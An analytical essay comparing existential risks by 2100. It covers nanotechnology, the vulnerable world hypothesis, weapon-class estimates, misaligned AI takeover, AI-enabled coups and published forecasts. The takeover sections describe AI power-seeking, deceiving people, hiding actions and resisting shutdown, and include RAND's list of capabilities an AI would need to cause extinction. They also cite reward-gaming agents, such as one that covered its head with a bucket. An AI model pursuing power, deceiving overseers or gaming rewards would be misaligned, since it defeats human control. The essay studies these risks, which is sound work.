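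Smalley's objection is strong against a machine that handles atoms one by one, but weaker against Drexler's proposal. Reliability is the harder problem. A cube of diamond a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about 180 billion atoms, so even one error per million placements would leave 180,000 mistakes. In 1989, IBM researchers arranged 35 xenon atoms to spell the company's name, but they worked slowly and close to absolute zero. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or product range of such manufacturing.

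People have sometimes correctly foreseen technologies from physics alone. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. But his conclusion rested on one equation and the known energy of some fuels, whereas Drexler's machines would need long sequences of reactions that nobody has tried. Forethought expects nanotechnology to come late in any burst of progress and sees limited value in preparing for it now. A small probability by 2100 seems right, with most of the danger coming from simpler systems closer to biology.

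### The vulnerable world hypothesis

New weapons could also be dangerous because they are easy to make. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment about "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large organisations can produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too.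 Governments could not have removed all the glass and metal. Even if only a tiny fraction of people wanted to destroy a city, there would have been hundreds of them, and they would have destroyed hundreds of cities.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will eventually reach a level where devastation is extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably settle the most serious disputes between states, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

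Easy weapons are only one way for this to happen. A technology might instead favor whichever state attacks first, or give billions of people a reason to take small actions that add up to disaster. It might also have a hidden danger. Before the first nuclear test, scientists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But in 1954 their successors predicted a yield of about six megatons for a hydrogen bomb that yielded 15.

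Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, which is well short of existential catastrophe. The hypothesis could therefore be true without adding much existential risk.

Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts the related claim that small groups are becoming more destructive, and says he has never seen a data series that shows it. He quotes Kevin Kelly, who wrote in 2012 that a lone individual can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago, and Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage small actors do. Kelly's claim may be too strong, since a co-pilot killed 149 other people in 2015 by crashing an airliner. Still, the lack of a clear trend is evidence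 that black balls of this kind are rare. It is weaker evidence that none exist, because easily made nuclear weapons would have caused a sudden jump in destructive power with no trend beforehand.

### Surveillance as a remedy

If anyone could destroy a city, police would have to stop every attempt. To show what this might take, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person, the system would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, or roughly 1% of world output.

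According to a commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Bostrom claims only that mass surveillance would be necessary if a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions, not that we should start watching everyone now, as critics sometimes suggest. For less extreme dangers, Bostrom also suggests much milder measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and a few closely monitored suppliers of made-to-order DNA.

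But universal surveillance would not stop a government from using the weapons itself, which is why Bostrom adds strong global governance. It would also enable a state to crush all opposition. Suppose easily made weapons carry an existential risk of 0.1% and surveillance removes nine-tenths of it. If surveillance also adds more than a 0.09% chance of a permanent world dictatorship, it increases existential risk overall. It would be hard to be sure that the chance was that low.

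Bostrom says almost nothing about such downsides because he thinks people already know them well. Hanson objects that someone looking for new reasons to want more government should look equally hard for new reasons to fear it. He also worries that extreme but unlikely cases make bad law, since people can invent them on both sides. This is a good argument against building the system in advance, but it would be less persuasive after the first few cities had been destroyed, and by then it might be too late to build one carefully.

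### Cheaper design, more attackers

A weapon needs a design and the means to build it. AI makes the design cheaper, and AI itself is becoming less expensive. Forethought reports that the price of running a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell 500-fold in under three years, and that the computing needed to train a model of a given quality falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, an AI system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $4 million in five years. A government might be able to guard the first AI system that can design a new weapon, but control would be much harder once there were a hundred such systems.

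The expected number of attackers is the number of people able to attack times the share of them who would. If 2,000 specialists can make a weapon and one person in a million would use it, the expected number is 0.002. If AI lets 20 million people make it, that rises to 20.

How much this matters depends on how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, which nobody knows in advance. Bostrom suggests treating each power of ten as about equally likely. If the possible numbers span five powers of ten, halving the number of willing attackers lowers the risk by only about six percentage points, but a thousandfold increase in people with the ability could raise it by 60 points. Persuading some would-be attackers to give up would therefore help much less than keeping the ability from spreading to millions.

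Easier design matters less when a weapon is hard to build. Someone with a perfect blueprint for a nuclear bomb still needs enriched uranium, and building a large drone swarm requires an industrial base. Easier design matters most for weapons that a small laboratory could make, and it would matter for many more if anyone who could pay were able to order from automated factories.

Falling costs also give some warning. If costs fall threefold each year, a $1 billion system will cost $1 million after about six years. Whoever has the first system could spend those years designing defences, if they recognise the danger and defences are possible.

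### Estimate the risk from past weapons

A rough estimate of the danger can start from how often new kinds of mass-killing weapon have appeared. The existential risk by 2100 is

P(X) = 1 − e^(−r × T × u × x)

Here r is the number of new classes of weapon per century of ordinary technical progress. T is the amount of progress by 2100, measured in these centuries of progress rather than calendar years to allow for AI speeding up research. The variable u is the chance that someone uses a new class before adequate defences exist, and x is the chance that this use causes an existential catastrophe.

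The number of new weapon classes that appeared between 1925 and 2025 depends on what qualifies. Nuclear weapons clearly do, and so do nerve agents, which German chemists discovered in 1936. Biological weapons produced on an industrial scale arguably qualify too, but the estimate leaves them out because engineered pathogens have a separate estimate. That leaves two classes. Counting only nuclear weapons would give one, and adding hydrogen bombs and autonomous swarms as separate classes would give four.

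The United States used the atomic bomb three weeks after first testing it, when no defence existed. Germany stockpiled nerve agents but never used them in battle. They were first used on a large scale in war in the 1980s, when Iraq attacked Iranian troops, some of whom had masks and antidotes. One of these two classes of weapon was therefore used before adequate defences existed, which suggests 50% for u, although two cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

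No new weapon has caused an existential catastrophe, but that is weak evidence about x. Laplace's rule of succession, applied to zero catastrophes in two cases, gives 1 in 4, but that figure comes almost entirely from the rule's starting assumption. The middle estimates for today's weapons are a better guide. They imply that about 1 in 5,000 nuclear wars and 1 in 1,000 large human-caused epidemics would cause an existential catastrophe. The middle column below uses a value between these, 1 in 2,000. All the numbers are illustrative.

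| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes per century of progress (r) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Centuries of progress by 2100 (T) | 0.74 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Chance of use before defences exist (u) | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Chance that the use is existential (x) | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Existential risk by 2100 | 1 in 340,000 | 1 in 1,300 | 11% |

The low column assumes that AI never speeds up weapons research. In the middle column, one decade brings about 86 years of progress, and progress continues at the ordinary pace for the other 64 years. In the high column, that decade brings 300 years of progress. The high value of x would follow if one in 20 new classes let an average person kill a million people or more, and one in five of those classes could kill everyone, which is roughly Bostrom's guess about such technologies.

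The last input, x, affects the risk most. With the other three at their middle values, changing x alone moves the risk from 1 in 33,000 to 1.5%. Changing the other three together while x stays at 1 in 2,000 moves it only from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 170. Whether AI will bring one century of progress or three therefore matters less than whether a new weapon could reach the isolated groups that would survive a nuclear war or an epidemic.

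An average weighted by probability could be much higher than the middle column. Someone who gave the high column a 1 in 20 chance would add more than 0.5% from that case alone, seven times the middle estimate. Yet the high column is hard to believe in full, since it implies between 11 and 12 uses of new mass-killing weapons by 2100. The past century may also be a poor guide. It included an unusually productive period in physics, which would make the count too high, but survivorship bias could make the danger look too low.

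This estimate covers drone swarms and atomically precise weapons, so adding separate figures for them would count them twice. The same applies to any new weapon that AI designs, unless it is a pathogen or a nuclear weapon.

Faster progress could either raise or lower u. If the chance of use is h per year and defences take L years to arrive, then u is 1 − e^(−h × L). At 2% a year, a wait of 20 years gives 33%. If AI speeds up defences tenfold along with weapons, the wait falls to two years and u to 4%. But if governments still need 20 years to agree on the defences, pay for them and install them, u stays at 33% while new weapons arrive ten times as often. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, is meant to shorten that wait. For weapons nobody can yet describe, it favours defences that would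 work against many of them, such as stored food, shelters, clean indoor air and factories that can switch quickly to making protective equipment.

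## Set the weapons beside misaligned AI and seizures of power

Wars end, epidemics run out of people to infect, and drone swarms run out of drones. Survivors can then rebuild, which is the main reason so few of these disasters would be existential. An AI system that had taken control of the world and meant to keep it could continue to search for survivors and stop them from rebuilding.

Many comparisons therefore put AI takeover first. Toby Ord gives misaligned AI a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over a century, 100 times his figure for nuclear war. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament were much less worried but ranked the two dangers in the same order. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%. These figures are about five times those that superforecasters and nuclear specialists, respectively,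 gave for nuclear war.

Individual estimates of AI risk vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear one. Hinton calls such numbers gut feelings. The estimates also cover different outcomes, because some people mean extinction and others include any loss of human control.

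### An opponent that plans

A nuclear war would leave survivors many centuries to rebuild, but an AI system that controlled the world's weapons could prevent rebuilding indefinitely by destroying each new power station.

An AI that took over might not need to hunt anyone down. Many forecasters in the tournament argued that AI would have no reason to bother with remote tribes that posed no threat. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, by the group AISafety.info, replies that these people would still have to live with the side effects of an industrial base that kept doubling, such as waste heat. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power. Ten doublings would bring that to roughly 20,000 terawatts, a sixth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. If the power came from nuclear fusion, or any other source that adds heat, the planet would warm by roughly 10°C.

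### The argument in six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote the best-known version of the takeover argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets it out as six premises. In 2021 Carlsmith gave each premise a probability of coming true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| People become able to build, at a reasonable price, AI that can plan and act well enough to gain real power | 65% | Progress may stall |
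| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | Simpler tools may do the job |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look useful | 40% | Models already understand human values fairly well |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people and do great damage | 65% | An agent can want some power without wanting all of it |
| This grows until humanity has no power left | 40% | People may stop it in time |
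| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | What replaces human rule might be good |

The product of the premises' probabilities is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than in 2021, because AI systems already do a large share of the work in software and AI research, and companies are racing to build better ones. Raising both to 95% and leaving the rest unchanged gives 9%.

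These premises can be grouped into the same two probabilities. The first four give the chance of the event, a serious attempt by misaligned AI to take power, which is 13.5% on Carlsmith's numbers. The last two give the chance that such an attempt causes an existential catastrophe, which is 38%. A full nuclear exchange has about a 7% chance of happening by 2100, so it is about half as likely as the AI event. But 38% is 190 times the middle estimate of 0.2% for the chance that a full exchange causes an existential catastrophe. Nearly all of the difference between the two risks comes from this second probability.

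### Wanting power and wanting all of it

The usual explanation for why AI would seek power without being told to is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. An AI system built to cure a disease and one built to make money would both do better with more computing power, and neither could succeed if someone switched it off.

Thorstad grants that power is useful for many goals but denies that this means AI systems would take over. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. And most people who want more money or influence don't want to rule the world. The takeover argument works only if AI systems want power so badly that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

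Misaligned training might produce such systems. Designers reward something they can measure, and the AI may learn to pursue that measure instead of what the designers wanted. For example, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing few dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. An AI can also pursue the wrong goal in a new setting. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

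Thorstad points out that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions far better. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and explained why that would be wrong.

A model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do when acting on its own. Most models would presumably condemn nuclear war if asked, yet at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's simulated crises this year, though the rules rewarded escalation. Axios also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. But it reports that experts generally don't think today's chatbots are plotting against us, and that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged current systems unable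 to cause a loss of control. They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. The evidence from 2026 therefore supports the claim that AI will sometimes do harm nobody intended much more strongly than the claim that it will seek total power.

Thorstad's objection lowers the probability of the fourth premise without refuting it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that critics like him find a lack of support for power-seeking, which is different from evidence against it. Another sceptical argument is that a capable AI system would usually find a more direct way to reach its goal than gathering power, but *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) doubts that great power would offer no advantage over a moderate amount. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), AI systems that don't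 put gaining power first are likely to lose influence in competition with those that do, so a few ambitious systems might be enough. The same paper quotes Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, which found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none.

### Could people stop it?

Many critics accept that a superintelligent AI might have bad goals but expect people to step in first. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of this reply. The psychologist Steven Pinker advises against building an all-powerful, malevolent computer. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. Blake Richards and colleagues argue that AI depends on people for electricity and chips, much as we depend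 on plants for oxygen. It would therefore have reason to preserve us until machines ran the whole economy, and we would have many chances to stop before then.

Swoboda and colleagues answer that anyone relying on safeguards applied after superintelligence exists underestimates it. By definition, it would plan and persuade better than people, so it could earn money on financial markets and manipulate people into helping it.

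This answer is convincing for a system far beyond human ability, but the first AI to try a takeover may be only slightly better than people at most things. It would still need power stations and repair crews, and it might fail. The safeguards that come earlier are more promising, although they work only if people recognise the danger and agree to stop. Companies also want to build a fully automated economy, so people may mistake the last good moment to stop for an ordinary business success.

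### RAND's study of three methods

In 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines the physical side of the problem. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out, and tried to disprove it. Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as success. They considered three methods.

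**Nuclear weapons.** AI might cause a nuclear war if a government gave it a role in launch decisions, if it deceived the people who make those decisions, or if it broke into the command network. The researchers found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Even if AI launched every warhead, the resulting nuclear winter would probably leave survivors, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland.

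The team could not decide whether pathogens were likely to cause human extinction, but could not rule it out. AI might design and spread a combination of diseases that killed nearly everyone who caught them. It would then need human helpers or capable robots to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's warning that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" as people died.

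**Greenhouse gases.** Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would leave nowhere habitable. The researchers called this a true extinction threat that might disprove their hypothesis, though they could not say how AI would be instrumental in it.

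These gases would reach every island and bunker, which makes them more like mirror bacteria than war. They would also be very hard to make in secret. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported emissions of a banned gas at about 13,000 tonnes a year, and an attacker would need more than 10,000 times that amount. Storing the gas and releasing it all at once would avoid early detection in the air, but a chemical industry of that size is difficult to hide. No government would survive the result, so the danger comes almost entirely from an AI system that doesn't need a habitable planet.

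The study found that AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these methods:

- the aim of killing everyone
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, or to deceive them and hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

The researchers expect the attempt to fail if any of the four is missing. They think someone could build AI that has all four, perhaps unintentionally. They also say that methods could be combined. For example, a disease might not have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then hit the surviving population centres.

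Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people want its benefits and the danger is very uncertain. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics and funding AI safety research, all of which would be worth doing even if AI posed no extinction risk.

### Control comes before killing

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects that an AI system much smarter than RAND's researchers would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods they thought of. Its more important objection is that conquerors rarely win by killing everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people, or roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million. An AI system could likewise take control first, then cause extinction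 by any method and over any length of time.

A commenter defends RAND's narrow scope, saying that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools and that critics should name another one. That demand is fair when the claim is about fast extinction, and the Observatory admits its own scenario is speculative. The Dutch example is also less frightening than it looks, because Germany had already invaded, its occupation relied on many people, and foreign armies ended it within five years. An AI system that controlled the whole world would face no foreign armies, but it would have to defeat them all to gain that control.

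RAND's study gives good reason to think that killing everyone quickly with known weapons is very hard. It has little bearing on existential catastrophe in the wider sense, which includes permanent loss of control even if billions of people survive. Taking control also requires less than causing extinction. An AI system that sought only power would not need to aim to kill everyone, and it could keep running without robots by paying or forcing people to maintain it.

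Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a rough guess that a takeover would kill about half of humanity on average and lead to extinction about 25% of the time. Most of the extinction risk comes from industrial expansion, and less comes from killing during the takeover or from AI that actively wants people dead. Keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources eventually available to the AI, so even a very slight concern for people might save them. A commenter puts the chance that AI would care even that much at only 10% to 15%, which would make extinction far more likely.

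The 25% figure also helps compare published estimates. *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10%. If AI could kill everyone only through a takeover, and one takeover in four caused extinction, Hubinger's figure would imply more than a 40% chance of takeover within ten years.

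People could also lose control without a fight. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux describes his work with Alvin Moon, who co-wrote the extinction study, on how groups of people could gradually stop making their own decisions. Organisations might automate people out of decisions, let AI systems act as members of the deciding group, or let AI choose which options people see. Each step could be sensible, yet in the end no human would be deciding anything. Going back would be hard because people would have lost the skills, removing the AI would be expensive, and the AI systems would have to agree to give up power. Boudreaux and Moon have built a mathematical model to track this loss of control, but it doesn't estimate how likely the loss is. The loss would count as an AI takeover only if the systems' goals conflicted with human interests.

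### Rule by a few people with loyal machines

People could use AI to take power permanently without killing many others. *AI-enabled coups* observes that even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to obey. In August 1991 hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but the special forces they counted on to storm the Russian parliament refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Automated forces that obeyed only the plotters would remove this protection.

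The effect could be large. If a coup needs 1,000 people and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing or exposing it, the chance that everyone cooperates is about 1 in 23,000. If machines do most of the work and the coup needs only 20 people, that chance rises to about 82%.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could…* (Wiblin, 2025) covers three ways AI might enable a coup. Plotters could turn a country's existing armed forces against its government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power. In any of these cases, someone might have given the AI a secret loyalty during its development, so that it served the public until the plotters needed it. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the top AI projects. *AI-enabled coups* warns that even established democracies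 are at risk.

Coups are common, but none has caused an existential catastrophe. About half of the nearly 500 attempts since 1950 succeeded, and none gave anyone control of the world. A ruler who took one country would still face the others, some with nuclear weapons. To control those countries too, the ruler would need a lasting lead in AI or enough industry to overwhelm every rival, and the rivals might attack before the ruler had either.

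The regime would also have to last. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has even odds of surviving for 69 years, about as long as the Soviet Union existed. For even odds of surviving a million years, the yearly chance would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million. Past regimes fell because rulers died, armies changed sides, economies failed or foreigners invaded. Loyal AI could weaken these causes by enforcing a dead ruler's instructions, policing a population whose labour nobody needed, and running the economy. A world government would also have no foreign enemies.

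Several things could still bring such a regime down. Its rulers might fight one another, or an heir might restore elections. Hackers could find a flaw that every copy of the police software shares. The regime is probably most vulnerable in its early years, before it has had time to remove these weaknesses.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who attempt an AI-enabled coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The commenter adds that if the AI handed power back to the plotters as instructed, that would be some evidence that alignment was working. So AI that is easier to control lowers the risk of an AI takeover but may raise the risk of dictatorship.

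### Rough odds

The estimates below use the same chain as those for weapons. They are judgments, since neither kind of catastrophe has ever happened.

| By 2100 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI makes a serious attempt to take power | 2% | 15% | 50% |
| Chance that this is existential | 5% | 33% | 70% |
| **Existential risk from AI takeover** | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 35% |
| A small group uses AI to seize a major country | 1% | 10% | 30% |
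| Chance that its rule becomes worldwide, permanent and terrible | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| **Existential risk from seizures of power** | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 6% |

The middle estimate for the chance of an attempt, 15%, is close to Carlsmith's 13.5%. Powerful AI now looks more likely to arrive than it did in 2021, but Thorstad's objections make extreme power-seeking seem somewhat less likely. Most of this risk is a transition risk, concentrated in the years when people first hand important work to systems they can't fully check.

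The resulting 5% is about 350 times the middle estimate for a full nuclear exchange with today's arsenals. A sceptic who accepted the 15% would have to put the chance of success below about 1 in 1,000 to rank AI takeover below such an exchange. The ranking is uncertain, though, because the high estimate for nuclear war, 1 in 290, is greater than the low estimate for AI takeover.

### Weapons as means

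Nuclear weapons, pathogens and drones also appear in these scenarios as tools that an AI system or a dictator might use. For example, an AI system might trick officials into starting a nuclear war, then take control of what is left. An analyst could classify this as nuclear war, because warheads caused most of the deaths, or as AI takeover, because the AI system planned the war and kept the survivors from recovering.

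The choice can change the ranking even when everyone agrees on the facts. If half of all AI takeovers used an engineered pathogen, filing those under pathogens would raise the middle estimate for pathogens, excluding mirror bacteria, from 1 in 2,700 to slightly over 2.5%. The estimate for AI takeover would fall to 2.5%, putting pathogens narrowly first. Filing the shared cases under both headings would count 2.5 percentage points of risk twice, so each catastrophe needs a single heading before anyone adds up the estimates.

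## Combine the routes without counting any twice

Most published estimates of existential risk put AI ahead of nuclear war and engineered pathogens. The estimates for each risk differ by a factor of ten or more, partly because they measure different outcomes.

### The published estimates

In the best-known table, published in 2020, Toby Ord estimates the chance of existential catastrophe over the following century as 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. He adds 1 in 30 for man-made dangers nobody has foreseen and 1 in 50 for a mixed group that includes dystopias and nanotechnology. His estimate of the total risk is 1 in 6.

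These estimates are Ord's own judgments, and he says each could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* calls that range surprisingly narrow for such a topic. It also discusses which dangers the 1 in 10 covers. Ord mostly describes an AI system taking control, but he also mentions people misusing powerful AI, so his figure may include some cases of people seizing power.

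In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord described how the risks had changed but gave no new numbers. He thought climate risk was down, because emissions were well below the worst scenarios and scientists had narrowed their estimate of the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk was up. One reason he hadn't rated it higher in 2020 was that nobody knew of a way for existing arsenals to cause extinction, but he now expected arsenals to grow. He called the picture mixed for pandemics, because vaccines had become much faster to develop but dangerous biology had become easier. It was also mixed for AI, because companies were racing but language models encoded a lot of information about human values and weren't inherently agents. The last point is less reassuring now that developers have turned language models into agents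 that can work alone for hours.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament put similar questions to 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. From June to October, they made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them over four stages. Because the institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, it used "reciprocal scoring" for the long-range questions, in which forecasters also predicted other participants' answers and earned more the closer they came. It also gave prizes for persuasive written arguments. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

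The newest comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In May and June 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts about catastrophes of the same size in two scenarios. In the "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the "rapid" scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

A survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks is also useful for comparison. Aird (2020) includes its median answers in a database of existential risk estimates.

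| Source | Outcome | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear war | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 17% |
| Conference survey, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2% | 1% | 19% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | – | 0.55% | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 1% |
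| Tournament experts, 2022 | Over a tenth of humanity dead, by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 8% | 20% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Over a tenth of humanity dead, by 2100 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 4% | 9% |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | Over a tenth of humanity dead, by 2100 | 10% | – | – | 15% |

The experts' rows for 2022 show the median estimate for each cause from specialists in that field. The figures for pathogens come from separate surveys, as *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes. The 2008 participants also gave 5% to weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, the same as AI. Few people would rank those two together today, which suggests that expert opinion on unbuilt technology can change quickly.

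The superforecasters, who were the forecasters least worried about AI, thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing each risk's probability of extinction by its probability of killing a tenth of humanity gives an 18% chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction, against about 2% for a nuclear one.

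RAND took a different approach for the US government, which a 2022 law required to assess global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) covered AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They gave frequencies that could be estimated from geological evidence, such as one supereruption in about 15,000 years. For nuclear war, they reported only that published estimates for this century range from negligible to more than 80%, and they called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain".

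Willis and colleagues compared the six risks by how far the harm would spread and how good the evidence was, rather than by probability. They found little evidence on AI or engineered pandemics, and much better evidence on asteroids. They treated AI largely as an amplifier of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, though they also included human disempowerment. Their comparison is a sensible way to show an agency where it can write plans and where it needs more research. But RAND's assessment is little help to a government deciding how to divide its budget between AI and nuclear war.

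Some rankings of global risks aren't about existential risks. The World Academy of Art and Science reports that the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey of more than 900 experts ranked "geoeconomic confrontation" first and misinformation second. That ranking may be useful to a finance minister, but it can't be compared with Ord's.

### Why the estimates disagree

Ord's 1 in 6 is higher than the superforecasters' 1 in 100 partly because he counts permanent dictatorship and unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, and partly because his period is about 20 years longer. But the tournament's experts answered the same question as the superforecasters and still estimated six times the risk.

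They disagreed about more than when advanced AI would arrive. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI able to replace all human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

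The rest probably comes from where people start. Someone who starts from the fact that no technology has ever destroyed humanity will need a lot of evidence to go above 1%, while someone who starts from a mechanism, such as a system that is smarter than people and has the wrong goals, will want a reason to go below it. The choice of experts also matters. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long worried about existential risk.

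Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument, even though participants had an incentive to share their best arguments. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, since nobody would soon prove them wrong. In line with this, those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

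Early results do not show whom to trust either. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared them with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. But people's short-range accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, though the median of the whole group did somewhat better.

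The surprise about AI still justifies adjusting the forecasts. The superforecasters' 0.38% includes a large chance that very capable AI would not arrive in time to matter, which now looks much less likely. Their 1% and the experts' 6% assume that it does arrive, so they are better guides to what the two groups' arguments imply today.

The wording of a question can change estimates by more than these differences. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities and would presumably show a smaller effect, but nobody had tested that in the tournament. Agreement between estimates is also weak evidence, because many of the people who made them had already seen one another's numbers, as Aird warns.

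### Add up the risks

Suppose the routes are independent, so that one happening doesn't change the chance of another. The chance of avoiding all of them is then the product of the chances of avoiding each, and the total risk is whatever remains:

P(any) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Applying this method to every line in Ord's table gives 17.8%. Adding the lines gives 19.0%, which is too high because it double-counts cases where two catastrophes would each have been enough. Ord's own estimate of 1 in 6, or 16.7%, is close to 17.8% given how much he rounded.

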